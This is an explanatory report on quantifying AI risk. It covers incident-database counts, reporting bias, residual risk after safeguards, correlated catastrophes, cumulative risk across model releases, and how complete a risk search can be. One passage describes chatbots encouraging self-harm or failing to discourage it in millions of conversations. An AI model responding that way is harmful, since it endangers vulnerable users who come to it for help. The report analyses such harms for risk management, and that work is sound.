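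The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of how much harm occurred, because one entry may cover a single event or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described many users or chatbots.

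Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77, but many were duplicates or general reports. After removing these, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then used figures from OpenAI and data on chatbot use to estimate totals for the United States. Conversations in which people sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from 60% to about 33%.

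These estimates are rough. OpenAI had measured responses in deliberately challenging conversations, so applying its percentages to all such conversations probably overstates the harm. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, the example shows why an analyst can't tell from a rising count whether AI has become more dangerous, because more people may be using it or journalists may be paying more attention.

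Several studies explain how reporting distorts the record:

- **Language and volunteers:** *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that only a very small fraction of incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all through reports in English. A single busy volunteer may submit many of the reports on one incident.
- **Fame:** *Whose Risks Count?* warns that databases contain too many incidents involving large companies from the English-speaking world.
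- **Novelty:** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but journalists lose interest in failures that become routine. It suspects that the second effect is much larger.
- **Speed:** *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

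Deliberate attacks are even harder to count, because attackers don't announce how often they use AI and few people report attacks that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Ransomware is the best documented of the four scenarios, but an incident database still can't show how many attacks were attempted or how likely an attempt is to succeed. It contains no data on an epidemic started by a lone attacker, because none has happened.

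New laws will help only a little. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only a few developers and only very severe events, and don't require public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI.

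### Controls that the scenarios leave out

Engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before anyone adds protection, from residual risk, the risk that remains afterwards. The ransomware, worm and lone-attacker models come close to estimating inherent risk, at least for safeguards in AI models. They describe what could happen if those safeguards failed or a developer never added them.

This assumption is realistic for models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how the model is used or take it back. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that such models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A closed model's safeguards may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for only about that long. The gap may be smaller in biology. A downloadable model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage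 points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

A developer deciding whether to release a closed model needs to know how much risk would remain with safeguards in place. Righetti's medians imply 12,000 additional deaths a year from lone attackers if AI crosses two thresholds without further safeguards. If safeguards prevented 90% of those deaths, 1,200 would remain, compared with 6,000 if they prevented only 50%. The effectiveness of safeguards therefore matters as much as many of the biological estimates, but developers have little evidence about it.

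Ziosi and colleagues find that evidence about how well AI controls work is "severely limited". Several catalogues list possible safeguards, but they don't show how often those safeguards fail. Engineers in older industries have learned the limits of their controls over years of operation, but an AI developer may replace both the model and its safeguards before anyone has collected a year of data.

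The scenarios also assume that most defences outside the model stay the same. Their estimates could be too high if, for example, software companies use AI to fix flaws before criminals find them, or too low if hospitals or utilities cut security staff because they trust an AI tool that doesn't work well.

### Harm in other units and at later stages

Measuring harm in a single unit lets analysts compare scenarios, but it leaves out any harm the unit doesn't measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses dollars for simplicity, and acknowledges that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths.

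Halstead and Righetti give examples of attacks that look small when measured in dollars. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did relatively little economic damage but may have had important political effects. In 2015, Chinese hackers took security-clearance data on millions of Americans from a government office, a theft that could matter for years without closing any businesses.

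Leaving out deaths can also change which threshold an event reaches. Suppose a blackout costs businesses $10 billion and kills 1,000 people. At $8.75 million per death, the value that Righetti used, the deaths add $8.75 billion. A register that records only business losses would include little more than half of the total. The simplest remedy is to list money, deaths and other harms separately, so that readers don't have to accept one analyst's way of converting them all into dollars.

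Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often assess models early, although many harms appear only after other companies build the models into products and large numbers of people use them. For example, a developer might test whether a model answers schoolchildren's questions accurately. Another company could then turn the model into a tutor that is available all night, and some pupils might come to rely on it for companionship, even if its answers are still as accurate as they were in the test.

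Developers can't foresee every product, but they can ask business customers what they have built and what has gone wrong. Those customers often know more about their users than the developer does, so they should keep their own registers.

### One advance, several risks

A model that gets better at planning long projects might help a hacker, a bioterrorist and a group attacking the power grid. GovAI's grid report warned of this kind of overlap, which readers can miss when each risk has its own scenario.

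Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that next year's best model will be far better at planning. With such a model in use, a destructive worm and an engineered epidemic each have a 20% chance of happening. Without it, each has a 1% chance. The overall probability of each disaster is then:

(0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 2.9%

An analyst who treats the two as independent would multiply 2.9% by 2.9% and conclude that the chance of both is 0.08%. But the same advance raises both risks. Assuming that the disasters are otherwise unrelated, the correct calculation is:

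(0.1 × 20% × 20%) + (0.9 × 1% × 1%) ≈ 0.41%

The chance of both disasters happening is almost five times as high as the analyst thought. Together, they could also do more damage than the two would separately, because hospitals without working computers would struggle to treat the victims of an epidemic.

An analyst could add up the average losses from each disaster even if the two disasters are not independent, provided that neither makes the other worse. Dependence matters most to those who must prepare for the worst year, such as governments and insurers.

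Assessing risks separately can also make a worthwhile safeguard look too expensive. Imagine that protecting a model from theft costs $5 billion a year and prevents an expected $3 billion in damage from worms and $4 billion from epidemics. A developer that considers each risk separately would reject the protection both times, even though its total benefits exceed its cost by $2 billion.

Analysts can address part of this problem by describing one plausible future model, including its abilities and who has access to it, and then estimating all the risks it would create. The existing scenarios start from different models. The worm study assumes an advance in developing exploits and the bioterrorism study assumes an advance in laboratory coaching, but neither estimates how likely one model is to have both abilities.

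### A rising total hidden by small steps

Companies that compare each new model with their previous one can fail to notice risk building up over successive models, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and each new model raises it by a fifth. A company promises not to release a model that raises the risk by more than 25% compared with the previous one. Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is:

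1% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2%

If the company had kept the original 1% as its baseline, the second model would have failed, because it raised the risk to 1.44%.

European transport regulators use a French principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Because this rule allows no increase in risk, risk can't build up under it the way it can under a rule that allows a small increase each time.

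Competition makes the choice of baseline harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses whether a company should count the risk from its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline. If every company does, each can justify a dangerous release by predicting that the others will be reckless. The paper also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

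Companies have a reasonable argument for estimating how much risk a new model adds beyond those already available. If anybody can download an equally dangerous model, holding back the new one may prevent very little harm. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to comparisons with every available model, because some widely available ones already lack sufficient safeguards. With such comparisons, a bad release by one company would lower the standard for all the others.

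Somebody also has to track the total risk added by all companies' models. A single company can't easily do this, because it doesn't know how much its competitors' models add. A regulator could, if companies reported their estimates against the same fixed baseline. The published scenarios don't yet share one. The ransomware model compares AI-assisted attackers with attackers who have no useful AI, while the worm model starts from the AI of 2025. Adding their results would count the effect of existing AI in one case but not in the other.

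### Whether a search can ever be complete

Engineers can list the ways a brake may fail because they know what a brake is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the system around it, all of which users keep changing. On this view, no developer can honestly claim to have identified all of its model's risks.

Even SaferAI's detailed method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack. Testing doesn't solve this problem either. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

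The MIT AI Risk Repository has also more than doubled since its release, to over 1,700 entries by June 2026, according to Zhang. If nearly every risk had already been described, there would probably be few new entries, although some of the additions may be duplicates.

The best reply is that harms are easier to list than uses. People might use a model for countless things, but there are far fewer ways for a million people to die within a year. An analyst can start with causes such as disease, war, famine and the failure of essential services, and ask how AI could contribute to each. The analyst can ignore abilities such as writing recipes unless they could contribute to one of those causes.

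Searching backward from consequences has limits. A developer can't design a safeguard against "famine" until somebody describes how AI could lead to one. The approach also works less well for losses of freedom or influence, because people disagree about which losses belong on the list. But it is a much smaller task than predicting every use of AI.

A developer could even estimate how much its search has missed. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams looking for risks could do something similar. If one team finds 40 risks and the other finds 50, with 20 in common, the estimated total is:

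40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams have found 70 different risks, so about 30 are missing. This estimate would probably be too low. The method relies on the teams searching independently and on every risk being equally easy to find, but people with similar training tend to notice the same things. The teams would also have to agree on what counts as one risk. Even so, a small overlap between their lists would be a clear sign that the search was far from finished.

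The critics are right that a complete list is impossible, but that is a poor reason to search less. For each serious harm it knows about, a developer can still consider every field in the register and record what it left blank. It can then return to the register when something important changes, such as the arrival of a new model, an existing model gaining access to email or payments, a large fall in that model's price, or an incident at another company.

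A developer that keeps control of its model can restrict or withdraw it if somebody discovers a danger that was missing from the list. It can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so it has more reason to search thoroughly for dangers before releasing a model for download.
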